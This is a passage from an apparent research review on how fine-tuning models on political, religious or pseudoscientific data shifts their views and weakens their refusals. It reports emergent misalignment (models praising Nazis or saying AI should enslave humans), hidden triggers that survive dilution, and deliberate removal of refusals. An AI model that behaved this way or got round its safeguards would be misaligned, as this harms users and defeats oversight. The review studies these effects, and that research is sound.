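|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0% | 94.6% |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 | 28% | 94.1% |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0% | 94.8% |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 | 1% | 94.5% |
| Right-coded music | 0.65 | 0.30 | 51% | 95.5% |
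| Left-coded music | 0.28 | 0.40 | 6% | 93.6% |
| Workplace diversity advice | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0% | 94.9% |
| Pseudoscientific food advice | 0.63 | 0.60 | 69% | 78.4% |

The first two columns of scores are hard to interpret because many of the prompts are leading. Some present a bigoted claim as common ground, and others ask the model to argue one side. The model trained on right-leaning economics became more extreme on the hard-left prompts too, almost as much as the one trained on left-leaning economics. The balanced model scored the same as the right-leaning one on the hard-right prompts. Much of the increase may therefore reflect a greater tendency to go along with the user, whatever the user's politics.

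The open questions largely avoid this problem and show a clear difference between the models. The balanced model gave no extreme answers, while the right-leaning one gave them 28% of the time. Its rate varied by subject, from 70% on Jewish people to zero on gay marriage and women in leadership. The average is imprecise because there were only eight questions, and its 95% interval runs from 7% to 48%.

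Left-leaning data also produced extreme answers. Training on left-leaning economics raised the score on the hard-left prompts by 0.26, compared with a 0.19 rise on the hard-right prompts after training on right-leaning economics. When prompted for the strongest case for violent revolution, the left-leaning model produced the argument that redistributing power usually takes violence or a credible threat of it.

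The left-leaning models look much safer on the open questions, but those questions were about ethnic groups, immigrants, transgender people, gay marriage and women in leadership, where extreme views are more often right-wing. When asked an equally open question about landlords, the model trained on left-coded music described those who live off inherited property as mostly parasites. A fair comparison would need more open questions like the one about landlords.

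The food-safety models pushed back less firmly than the original model when users described delusions or dangerous plans, such as giving up chemotherapy. Graham and colleagues wrote 40 such prompts and scored how firmly each model pushed back. The original model scored 0.74 and the one trained on pseudoscience scored 0.10. When a user was skipping insulin because they blamed their diabetes on blocked chakras, the pseudoscience model replied that clearing the body's energy pathways would restore the pancreas. Training on accurate food advice in a wellness tone lowered the score to 0.58, and training on supplement marketing lowered it to 0.59. Most of the political data sets had little effect or raised the score, but the practical version of right-leaning economics lowered it to 0.51, for no obvious reason.

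The model also gave pseudoscientific answers on subjects other than food. On a scale from 0 (rigorously scientific) to 1 (credulous), its scores rose from about 0.1 to nearly 1 on health, weather, and history and archaeology. This suggests that false health claims like those in Brighteon's material could make a model less reliable on unrelated subjects, although Adams trained Enoch on a much larger and more varied collection.

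It was also the only model to lose much ability at mathematics. All the others stayed within one percentage point of the original on GSM8K, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have found nothing wrong with the model trained on right-coded music.

### Why balanced data moved the model right

Training on balanced economics shifted GPT-4.1 to the right on all ten topics, by an average of about 0.05. Graham and colleagues conclude that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications compared with the original model's views. But GPT-4.1 started slightly left of centre. On economics questions held back from training, it averaged 0.54 before the training and 0.50, the middle of the scale, afterwards. At least on economics, the training may simply have made the model more neutral.

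Gemma's results fit this too. Its average fell from 0.58 to 0.52 after training on balanced economics, but only to 0.54 after training on right-leaning economics. But neutrality doesn't explain why the balanced GPT-4.1 scored higher on the hard-right prompts. A model that learns to present both sides of every economic question may start treating racial pseudoscience as one side of a legitimate debate.

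### A smaller effect in an open-weight model

For the replication, Graham and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on the same data. The average shift was −0.04 after training on right-leaning economics and +0.09 after left-leaning economics, compared with −0.19 and +0.17 for GPT-4.1. The effect was larger on the forced-choice test. The original Gemma picked the left-leaning answer 39% of the time. This fell to 21% after training on right-leaning economics and 12% after right-coded music, and rose to 46% after left-leaning economics.

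Gemma may have changed less because its training was less intensive. Larger adapters and more passes over the data both increased the shift. The researchers didn't repeat the tests for extreme views and dangerous delusions on Gemma, so the most worrying results come only from a closed model.

### Mixing in neutral data

Developers seldom train a model only on 200 answers about economics, and such narrow data might exaggerate the effect. Graham and colleagues therefore retrained GPT-4.1 on a mixture of half economics examples and half neutral ones about programming, productivity and everyday tasks.

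Mixing helped much more with the right-leaning data. The average shift fell to −0.02, and only two of the ten topics still showed a significant change. With the left-leaning data, about half the shift remained, and the change was still significant on all ten topics. The researchers think a shift to the right is easier to counteract because GPT-4.1 already leans left. Mixing also undid about 70% of the right-leaning model's increase in extremity on the hard-right prompts. They didn't rerun the hard-left prompts, so it isn't clear whether mixing made the left-leaning model less extreme.

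Chen and colleagues had tried much heavier dilution on Llama-2-7B, and one partisan example for every 50 from the Alpaca set still shifted the model substantially. Training on Alpaca alone also moved the model left, so the set wasn't entirely neutral.

Dilution can also hide a change instead of removing it. Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, described an example on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Qureshi, 2026). His team trained a model on normal recipes mixed with fish and seafood recipes that each included something poisonous. The model then answered most questions sensibly, including how to make money quickly, but when asked how to make money in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. Similarly, a politically tuned model might pass a general test of its views on crime but give slanted answers when a question about crime also mentions taxes.

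The two sets that imitate commercial projects partly answer the worry about realism. Training on 50 examples of workplace advice shifted GPT-4.1 to the left by 0.15, about 90% as much as training on left-leaning economics did. The slant in the workplace set is easy to see, though Graham and colleagues describe it as incidental to the set's purpose. One answer opposes a return to the office partly because it burdens carers and disabled staff, and another treats using a colleague's pronouns as basic respect. A company would probably realise that such data took a position on workplace issues, but it might not expect the model to also endorse disruptive action against fascists, as this one did.

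### Inferring a person from their answers

Evans favours the explanation that the model infers what kind of character would give the answers in the training data, and answers other questions as that character would. He developed this explanation for emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations.

In the original experiment, described in *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans's team trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then sometimes gave malicious advice, praised Nazis or argued that AI should enslave humans. A copy trained on secure code didn't do this, and neither did one trained on insecure code that users had requested for a stated reason. The apparent intention behind the code therefore seems to have mattered more than the code itself.

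A simplified version of the argument uses Bayes' rule:

P(character | answers) ∝ P(answers | character) × P(character)

Suppose one character is conservative on everything, and another is conservative on economics but liberal on crime. Both are equally likely to give the right-leaning economics answers, but the first is nine times as common in the text the model learned from. The answers don't change that ratio, so the model will mostly sound conservative on crime too. Models don't do this calculation explicitly, but training has a similar effect if it strengthens whichever character already fits the data best. Evans adds that nothing in a narrow data set pushes the other way. If OpenScriptura's interpretation of its conversion scores is correct, the same process could explain why Calvinist texts made its model more encouraging about joining other faiths.

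Jan Betley, Jorio Cocola, Evans and others tested the idea with data that contain no bad behaviour. As Evans told Qureshi, they trained a GPT model on 90 harmless facts about a person, such as a favourite soup and composer. Each fact fits many people, so a filter that checks one example at a time would have found nothing to remove, but together the facts fit Adolf Hitler. The model began giving Hitler's name as its own and expressing his political views, although the researchers had kept politics out of the data. The same method worked with US presidents, and Tekparmak later adapted it to religious habits.

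Training on one subject doesn't always shift other views in the expected direction. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 100 one-line answers each. One copy learned to name teams from the American South as its favourites, and the other to name teams from coastal states. Terry expected the Southern model to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal. Both models' views changed, but mostly in the same way and without a clear partisan direction. For example, both became more supportive of gun rights and of abortion.

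Terry suggests that the training may simply have taught the models to state opinions, or made them less coherent. When asked to explain an extreme rating, they sometimes contradicted it or wrote nonsense. Graham and colleagues correctly cite the study as an example of sports preferences shifting political beliefs, but don't mention that the two models didn't diverge from each other. A favourite team may be too weak a clue to someone's politics, while 100 answers from a country music fan who dislikes hip-hop and "filthy" lyrics are a much stronger one.

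### Looking inside the model

Some researchers have looked for such characters in the model's internal activity. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 study of OpenAI's models, found a pattern of activity that the researchers called a "toxic persona". Text quoting morally questionable characters activated this pattern most strongly, and artificially increasing it pushed the original model towards misalignment.

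Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, extended this to four open-weight models. They trained the models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, after which 17% to 35% of the answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. They then tested individual features, which are directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to recognisable content, by changing

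h′ = h + αd

Here h is the model's internal state, d is the feature's direction and α sets how strongly to add it. In a 27-billion-parameter Gemma, adding one feature linked to "evil" assistant characters produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, without any harmful training. Reversing a feature in a misaligned model could lower the rate of misaligned answers to about 1%. This is good evidence that such characters can cause misalignment. Graham and colleagues leave testing whether a single character also explains their political results to future work.

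Vetter and colleagues also found that the form of the data matters. They collected human-written web pages that strongly activated the harmful features, many of them about villains and domination. Training on these pages didn't reliably cause misalignment, but training on AI-written questions and answers based on the same content did. Graham and colleagues used AI-written answers too, so their results may overstate the effect of a community's own writing. In Agiza and colleagues' work on PoliTune, raw posts similarly had little effect until a larger model turned them into training examples.

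Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for individual neurons that carry political stance. They trained left-leaning and right-leaning copies of four small Llama and Qwen models on each of the topics from Chen and colleagues' data. For each neuron, they calculated

S = √(average of (a_right − a_left)²)

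where a_right and a_left are its activity in the two copies as they process the same text. About 4.35% of neurons differed strongly on all six topics, and the researchers called these general political neurons. Another 0.65% or so were specific to a topic. Copying the general neurons' activity from a right-leaning model into the original moved its answers to the right across topics, while copying the topic-specific ones mainly affected their own topic.

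The team then froze the general neurons during training. In the larger Llama, this reduced a measure of the unwanted shift on other topics from an average of 0.63 to 0.42, about a third. (The paper describes this as a 20% reduction, apparently because the score fell by about 0.2.) Freezing randomly chosen neurons didn't help. Freezing the general neurons nearly halved the spillover from training on race but hardly changed the spillover from training on science. The tests prompted the models for answers with a political leaning and sorted them only into left and right, so a model couldn't score as neutral.

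Shared neurons and inferred characters are compatible explanations, since the neurons could be part of how a model represents a conservative or progressive character. But some of the spread may come from simple associations between words. Graham and colleagues found that their right-leaning models became slightly more likely to choose right over left at a fork in the road, and clockwise over anticlockwise, while their left-leaning models shifted the opposite way. An inferred character doesn't seem to explain this result, because conservatives have no particular reason to prefer turning right.

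Freezing neurons requires access to the weights and a set of models with opposing views to identify which neurons to freeze. A simpler method might be to include training examples that show which subjects the new views should not affect. Graham and colleagues' neutral examples were mostly about programming and practical tasks, so they did not train the model to keep its old views on crime or health. Combining right-leaning economics examples with the original model's own answers on crime and health would test more directly whether training can change one set of views and leave the others alone.

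## Whether these models still refuse harmful requests

Narrow political training can make a model voice extreme opinions without necessarily making it willing to help someone commit a crime. A chat model can stop refusing harmful requests in three ways: further training of almost any kind may weaken refusals as a side effect, training on some values may make harmful answers more likely, and some developers remove refusals on purpose.

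### Harmless data can weaken refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration of the side effect. The researchers trained two chat models for a single pass over popular datasets not designed to cause harm. They sent each model 330 harmful requests, 30 from each of 11 categories that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share that got a 5, meaning the model fully complied.

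| Training data | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before and after | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (everyday instructions) | 0.3% → 16.1% | 5.5% → 31.8% |
| Dolly (everyday instructions) | 0.6% → 12.1% | 4.5% → 23.9% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% → 18.8% | Not tested |

The starting figures vary because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals further, while extra passes over the data didn't always do so. The models were most likely to comply with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models may have partly forgotten their safety training, or that learning to be helpful may conflict with learning to refuse.

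Both of those models are now old, and later results vary. Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each of six datasets. Four were harmless: Alpaca and collections of questions about law, cybersecurity and electrical engineering. The other two contained harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Across three kinds of automated jailbreak, attacks succeeded 18.8% of the time against the original model, between 20.0% and 21.7% against the copies trained on harmless data, and 42.5% and 61.7% against the two trained on harmful data. The percentages are consistent with 80 requests per jailbreak, or 240 attempts per model. If that is right, the largest rise after training on harmless data was about seven extra successes, which could be chance.

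Qi's team had changed every weight in Llama, while Pandey's used LoRA, but LoRA doesn't reliably protect refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that a small Gemma model and Llama 3.1 8B became substantially less safe after ordinary LoRA training on school mathematics problems, though the loss was smaller than after training on harmful data. Fine-tuning on harmless data can therefore weaken refusals, but how much depends heavily on the data and the training settings.

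### Which harmless examples do the damage

Pandey's team found that weaker safeguards went with datasets that had longer answers, more toxic language and a less varied vocabulary, with correlations of about 0.7. However, the two harmful datasets had the most toxic prompts and answers, and their answers also tended to be long. The analysis therefore can't show whether long answers weaken refusals when the content is harmless. The reported significance levels also fit 18 observations (six models, each attacked in three ways), although there were only six datasets. With six observations, a correlation of 0.7 wouldn't be statistically significant.

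Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *DataShield*. They examined a Llama 3 model's internal activity before and after training on harmless data, measuring separately how strongly the model registered a request as harmful and how inclined it was to comply. Its recognition of harm hardly changed, and harmful and harmless requests remained clearly distinguishable in its internal activity. Its inclination to comply rose much more, so the trained model was more likely to answer requests it still registered as harmful.

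The team then ranked training examples by how much each one increased the model's compliance with harmful requests, so that a maker could remove the worst ones before training. Examples with open-ended questions were more likely to weaken refusals, and the answers in those examples tended to be longer. This is a problem for value customisation because open questions with full answers are the usual way to teach a model a worldview. AI for the Church's 30,000 questions and answers have roughly this form, as do PoliTune's political examples. An ordinary toxicity filter would remove few sincere answers about prayer, even if they weakened refusals.

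### The trade-off in theory

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, worked out when learning new material should conflict with keeping old safety training. In one approach, the maker mixes safety examples into the new data and minimises

(loss on the new data) + λ × (loss on the safety examples)

where λ sets how much weight the safety examples get. Under idealised assumptions, including that the model is able to learn all the desired answers, the mixture limits performance on the new data by at most

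λ Σ D(x) · KL(x)

The sum covers only prompts x that occur in both sets. D(x) is the prompt's share of the safety set, and KL(x) measures how much the safe answers to it differ from the new ones. A prompt that makes up 1% of the safety set and has a KL of 2 adds 0.01 to the limit if λ is 0.5.

A model can in principle learn both its maker's values and the safety examples if the two sets of training data share no prompts. A catechism and a list of requests for malware have no prompts in common, so teaching a model doctrine shouldn't require it to stop refusing requests for malware. The maker's values and the safety examples conflict when they call for different answers to the same question, such as whether the followers of another religion are dangerous.

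The theory also suggests why added safety examples may not fully restore refusals. A maker who starts from a chat model usually doesn't have the original developer's safety data and has to use a substitute. The guarantee weakens as the substitute differs more from the original. Qi and colleagues had mixed safety examples into the Alpaca data when fine-tuning GPT-3.5. The rate of fully harmful answers was 5.5% before fine-tuning and 31.8% after fine-tuning without safety examples. It was 19.7% with 500 safety examples and 22.1% with 1,000.

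Another approach keeps the new weights within a distance ε of the old ones. The loss on the original safety data then rises by at most Lε, where L measures how sharply that loss changes near the starting point. This approach needs no safety examples, but in experiments it restricted what the model could learn more than mixing did.

These formulas set upper limits on how bad the trade-off can get under the paper's assumptions. They don't prove that any particular model must suffer one, despite the word "fundamental" in the paper's title. The experiments don't settle the question either, because the team measured "safety" by how well Llama-2-7B still fitted a set of general instructions and never tested refusals.

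### Do some values make a model more harmful?

This side effect of fine-tuning would be much the same whether the training data was about cookery or religion. To find out whether the values themselves matter, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, trained Llama-2-7B on 154 value profiles. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values: achievement, benevolence, conformity, hedonism, power, security, self-direction, stimulation, tradition and universalism. Fourteen profiles were extreme, with one value or one group of related values rated 6 and everything else rated 1. The other 140 came from real respondents to the European Social Survey. The researchers trained each model to write arguments that suited its profile, and then to give its level of agreement with statements about values.

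The team first asked the models to complete toxic sentence openings, ten times each. Before fine-tuning, the model produced at least one toxic completion for 17% of the openings, while the value-trained models did so for 31% on average. Copies trained on Alpaca, Dolly or grammar correction did so for only 5% to 6%, so fine-tuning in general can't explain the rise. The arguments used in value training weren't toxic either. An automatic classifier rated only five of more than 8,000 as more likely toxic than not.

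The increase in bias was less distinctive. The share of negative completions about disfavoured groups rose from 7.6% to 18.5%, but training on dialogue summaries raised it even more, to 22.4%.

Choi's team then used Qi's 330 requests and a second set of 700 to see which values went with which kinds of harm.

| Value | More harmful answers about | Fewer harmful answers about |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Sexual content, child abuse, physical harm, political campaigning | |
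| Power | Hate speech, discrimination | Deception, physical violence, terrorism, privacy violations |
| Stimulation | Discrimination | Illegal activity |
| Universalism | Deception, political campaigning | |
| Self-direction | Sexual content | |
| Conformity | Political campaigning | |
| Achievement | | Hate speech, sexual content |
| Security | | Tailored financial advice |

The proposed explanation is that a model trained on a person's values writes what that person might write, including harmful content. Psychologists have linked hedonism to delinquency, for example, and universalism to political activism. In a test that supports this explanation, telling the value-trained models to disregard self-direction lowered their harm score on sexual content from 4.10 to 2.45 out of 5, while a direct instruction to be safe lowered it only to 2.87. Telling the untrained model to disregard self-direction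 had much less effect. This remedy is awkward, though, because a community that has just taught a model a value won't want the model to disregard it.

The explanation doesn't fit every result. Models that prized power were less willing to help with violence, which the researchers attribute to arguments in the training data that violence must be prevented. They find the link between universalism and deception hard to explain. Ten values and 25 categories of harm make 250 possible links, and at the usual 5% threshold about a dozen would look significant by chance.

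These models also probably refused few harmful requests before they were trained on values. Before that training, the Llama model gave fully harmful answers to 65% of the requests for sexual content and 40% of those about deception. Qi's Llama chat model did so for less than 1% of the same set overall, so Choi's team almost certainly started from the base version. In the three categories with published before-and-after scores, the value-trained models were slightly less harmful than the untrained one. On political campaigning, for example, the average score fell from 3.94 to 3.50. The study is good evidence that values affect the kind of harm a model produces, but weak evidence that they break safeguards. It also reports no notable link between harm and tradition, the value closest to religious belief.

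In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) included chat models that had safety training. They used DPO to teach 15 values to eight versions of Llama, OLMo and Mistral models, using pairs of answers in which only one expressed the value. They then added a system prompt asking for the same value and tested the models on harmful instructions from AdvBench. Models taught empathy, honesty or respect for the law refused more often than before, while those taught violence or deception refused less often. Refusals fell most in models taught creativity. Scores on MMLU and school mathematics hardly changed.

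Differences in training set size weaken the comparison between values. The creativity set had 30,779 pairs and the violence set 637, so creativity may have done more damage because its set was about 48 times as large. The system prompt may also account for much of the effect. In the instruction-trained Mistral, fine-tuning alone raised the share of answers expressing the intended value from 2.8% to 4.5%, while the prompt alone raised it to 42.9%.

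Neither team trained a model on a party programme or a religious creed. Their results suggest that training a model on the values of a church that teaches compassion and obedience to the law is less likely to weaken its refusal of harmful requests than training it on those of a movement that celebrates defiance, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

### The same safety rules written as a creed

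A religious developer might hope a model will refuse more reliably if refusing is part of its faith. Zhang tested this in *Beyond Creed* by writing the same safety rules in four ways and teaching each version to three chat models.

The plain version was a list of twelve secular principles, such as not helping with fraud or weapons. The creed version turned them into the commandments of an invented religion, the faith of the Borrowed Spark, handed down by Saint Lumina. A third version added examples to the creed in which the model confessed its worldview, for instance when asked what it truly was. The last version, called non-identity, kept the commitments and much of the creed's rhetoric but removed the religion and all talk of what the model was. Its answers were also shorter and more direct.

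Each training set had 130 examples. A larger model wrote the answers, following the rules in one of the four versions. In three of the sets, 70 examples refused harmful requests, 30 refused jailbreaks and 30 answered harmless questions. The confession set replaced 20 of the harmless questions with confessions. Zhang trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter on each set for 100 steps, or about six passes through the data, and tested the resulting models on all 320 HarmBench requests. Two language models judged the answers and agreed on 84% of them. Zhang resolved the disagreements and borderline cases by hand, without seeing which model had written the answer.

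| Version of the rules | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 57.8% | 59.4% | 50.9% | 56.0% |
| Plain rules | 64.1% | 61.3% | 52.8% | 59.4% |
| Creed | 67.8% | 62.8% | 57.5% | 62.7% |
| Creed with confession | 63.7% | 63.4% | 54.1% | 60.4% |
| Non-identity | 74.4% | 74.1% | 76.9% | 75.1% |

The non-identity version refused most often in all three models, and its difference from the creed was statistically significant in each. Repeating the Llama runs with different random starting points changed the results by only about one percentage point. The confession lowered refusals in Llama and Gemma compared with the creed alone, and made no significant difference in Qwen.

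These results don't show that religious language harms safety. The creed did better on average than the plain rules, which had no religious language. The non-identity version had none either, but it also differed from the creed in its directness, which may have mattered more. A real creed might work better or worse than this invented one, because a model's pretraining data includes a great deal about Christianity and Islam but nothing about Saint Lumina.

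The total scores don't show that the non-identity versions' extra refusals came from different kinds of request in Qwen and Llama. HarmBench includes 80 requests to reproduce copyrighted material, such as song lyrics, which the original models almost always fulfilled. In Qwen, the non-identity version refused 36 more requests than the creed version, and 26 of those were about copyright. In Llama, the two versions did not differ on copyright requests, and most of the extra refusals were of harmful requests that supplied some background material.

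Zhang reports that the safety gains didn't reduce general knowledge. Within each model, the four trained versions differed by at most 0.24 percentage points on MMLU and 0.94 on a set of science questions. There are no scores for the models before this training, so the comparison shows that the non-identity version did about as well as the others, but not whether the training lowered the scores of all four.

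I don't think these scores rule out excessive refusal, although the paper claims they do. A model can answer multiple-choice questions well and still refuse to help a worried parent who asks about poisons. Some of Gemma's refusals on copyright were confused requests for more information, which suggests the training made it a little too ready to refuse. A test for excessive refusal, such as FalseReject, would have checked this.

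The most useful finding for a community developer is that 100 well-written refusals were enough to raise refusal rates in every model. Adding a similar number to a doctrinal dataset would take very little work. But Zhang didn't train the models on anything else at the same time, so it is unclear whether 100 refusals would still be enough if a model were also learning several thousand answers about theology.

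### Models built to refuse less

Some makers built faith models, such as Elohim-3.8B, to refuse less because ordinary safeguards blocked religious subjects. Their complaint is reasonable, since scripture contains war, slavery and sexual violence, and a cautious chatbot may decline to discuss a passage that a pastor has to preach on. But a model can discuss such passages without helping with violence. Microsoft's version of DeepSeek-R1 similarly became more open about politics without becoming more harmful.

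Training a model to refuse less in general is much less selective. The *DataShield* experiments suggest that harmless training makes a model more willing to comply overall. If so, training aimed directly at compliance is likely to affect requests that have nothing to do with religion. It needn't make the model noticeably worse at anything else. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Simon Lermen and others in which fine-tuning removed a large Llama model's safeguards without harming its general reasoning.

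By 2026, developers were using unrestricted models to build other models. Adams based one of his Neo models on an unrestricted model, and QCRI used others to write rejected answers for Fanar's training. These examples don't show how common the practice is, but they show that someone who wants a model without refusals no longer needs to know how to make one.

### Which makers have published a test

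The table covers the main models whose makers released them for others to use, along with PoliTune. A model counts as tested if someone sent it harmful requests and published the results.

| Model | Published test with harmful requests | What is known about its refusals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan | None known | The starting model had never learned to refuse |
| Neo and Enoch | None known | One Neo model started without refusals; Enoch's exact starting model is unclear |
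| PoliTune | None | The team tested only political positions |
| ChristianGPT | None | It started from a chat model with strong refusals |
| OpenScriptura's Reformed model | None | OpenScriptura tested only its treatment of religion |
| BibleAI | None | Its system prompt limits it to the Bible and Christianity |
| Alif-1.0 | None | The description lists safety features but gives no results |
| Muslim-6B | None | Its developer tested whether it stayed on topic |
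| Fanar-27B | Yes, by its maker | Better than Google's Gemma against jailbreaks, worse on "safety and alignment" |
| R1 1776 | Yes, by Microsoft | More harmful content than Microsoft's version |
| Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1 | Yes, by its maker | Less harmful content than R1 or R1 1776 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Safe | Yes, by its makers | The score combines crime with political censorship |

All the published tests come from large companies or a state-backed institute.

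Models that haven't been tested may still refuse harmful requests. ChristianGPT is the easiest to reason about because it started from Llama-2-7B-Chat, and Qi's team found that one pass over Alpaca weakened that model's refusals. ChristianGPT was trained on 30,000 answers written by GPT-3.5, so it probably lost some refusals too, though only a test could measure how many. The loss might be smaller if its developers used gentler training settings, or if GPT-3.5 declined some of the users' questions and so left a few refusals in the data.

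Even less is known about Enoch, because it isn't clear whether its starting model refused harmful requests in the first place. Enoch's false claims about climate change don't show whether it would help someone build a weapon. A polite model that quotes scripture accurately could also be very compliant with harmful requests.

A small developer can run the test, since a few hundred requests are enough. OpenScriptura would need to run it in English and Portuguese, with and without its recommended system prompt.

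A model that passes a short test may still fail fairly often. If it gives no harmful answers to n requests, its true rate of harmful answers to similar requests could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. That limit is just under 1% for HarmBench's 320 requests and about 15% for 18 prompts, the number that Muslim-6B's developer used to test its other behaviour.

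## What it means for values to be separable from capabilities

A developer who says that fine-tuning changed a model's values but not its abilities may be making one or more of three claims: the change took few resources, the model lost no abilities, and only the intended values changed. Any of these can be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

To show that a model's values can be changed cheaply, its maker has to publish the full cost, including failed attempts, and check that the new positions hold when questions are reworded or asked in other languages and when the model is compressed. The claim would be false if a lasting change needed something close to a new round of pretraining. The low costs that OpenScriptura and Rozado report support the claim for the positions they tested. But a cheap change may not last, since Perplexity's compressed model went back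 to refusing questions about China.

To show that a model lost no ability when it was tuned to new values, its maker has to run the same tests on it before and after tuning, including tests on subjects the values touch. Testing a copy tuned on a similar amount of neutral text also helps separate the effect of the values from the effect of fine-tuning in general. If only the value-tuned copy gets worse, the values were not separable from capabilities with that training data. If neither copy gets worse, the tests show separability only for the capabilities they covered.

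Makers check least whether fine-tuning changed any other values. Checking this requires measuring opinions that nobody meant to change. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on economics and found that its answers also shifted on all ten of the other topics.

### How tightly values are tied together

Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, put a number on this kind of spillover. They didn't fine-tune their three small open-weight models. They steered them, adding directions to their internal activity as Vetter and colleagues had. The directions came from two axes of the World Values Survey, an international poll. One runs from traditional to secular values and covers religion, obedience and national pride. The other runs from concern with survival to self-expression and covers trust, tolerance and political action. The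 models chose between two options in everyday dilemmas, and the researchers calculated

E = |shift on the other axis| / |shift on the intended axis|

A perfectly selective change would give an E of 0. The three models averaged between 0.72 and 0.81, so pushing a model one point towards traditional values also moved it about three quarters of a point on the other axis. Adding a prompt that described a person from a particular country lowered Llama's E to 0.53.

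The two axes are also correlated in people, at 0.474 across countries, and Dang and colleagues think the models may reflect this. If both axes have the same spread, that correlation means a country one unit higher on one axis is typically about half a unit higher on the other. The models' values therefore seem more strongly linked than people's, though the scales may not match exactly. A developer who wants a model to take religion more seriously could also get one that is warier of strangers.

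How related values shift also depends on the steering method. *Steering Geometry* (2026) compares several methods and finds that some shift related values much as a psychological theory of human values would predict, while others are about as accurate on the intended value but shift related ones unpredictably. A maker who tested only the intended value couldn't tell the two kinds of method apart. It isn't known whether fine-tuning methods differ in the same way.

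Values can also be entangled with abilities. *Value Entanglement* (2026) found a link between several open-weight models' ratings of a sentence's morality and their ratings of its grammar. The models' moral ratings closely matched people's, so the error seems to be in the grammar ratings. If so, changing what a model considers immoral could slightly change how it judges grammar.

### The orthogonality thesis

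Philosophers have asked more generally whether intelligence and goals are separable at all. The best-known answer is the orthogonality thesis, from Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that almost any level of intelligence "could in principle be combined with more or less any ...". Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, and "final goal" to mean something an agent pursues for its own sake. One of his examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

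Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong reading of the thesis, in which almost every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment, from a weak one, in which almost every pairing is possible in some environment or other.

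The thesis draws support from David Hume, who thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If so, an AI could learn any number of facts without coming to want anything in particular. Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if Hume is wrong. Even if moral truths motivate everyone who fully understands them, an AI could be a superb planner and lack whatever faculty that understanding takes. It could also have other desires strong enough to override that motivation.

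Fine-tuned chat models are only indirect evidence for or against this. A model trained to favour low taxes will give that opinion when asked, but it doesn't work to get taxes lowered, and a different system prompt may well get it to argue the opposite. Questionnaires and sample answers don't test for a final goal, which would show up in what an AI did over a long task, particularly when it met obstacles or a user told it to stop.

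The thesis is about what is possible "in principle", and Bostrom points out that a combination can be logically possible and still be hard to build. If a model got worse at mathematics when it acquired new politics, the thesis could still be true, because some other way of training might have changed its politics without harming its mathematics. A model that stayed good at mathematics would show only that one set of opinions can go with one level of ability.

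### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style to use with users. "Alignment" here means turning a base model into an assistant, whatever its values.

To test it, they trained a 65-billion-parameter Llama on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples. People compared its answers to 300 prompts with those of other chatbots, and judged them as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of a Llama trained on the 52,000 Alpaca examples. The model was weaker on safety, responding safely to 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent. Only 13 of its 1,000 training examples dealt with harmful requests.

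If the hypothesis is right, changing a model's values through fine-tuning should take little compute and leave its abilities intact, since the model acquired those in pretraining. But there is no reason to expect fine-tuning to change only the targeted values, since it may bring out a whole character, as Evans suggests.

The main objection is that people's preferences are a poor test of ability. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy got 14.7% of new problems right and the other got 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, comparing the two sets of answers, preferred the LIMA copy's 84% of the time. Raghavendra and colleagues also found that 100 examples were enough to fix most errors of format, while errors of reasoning kept falling as they added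 more. Accuracy roughly followed

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where D is the number of examples and b depends on the model and task. If b were 4, doubling the accuracy would take 16 times as many examples.

This is good evidence that later training improves a model's performance in mathematics, but the base model may already have had the ability and learned to use it from the worked problems.

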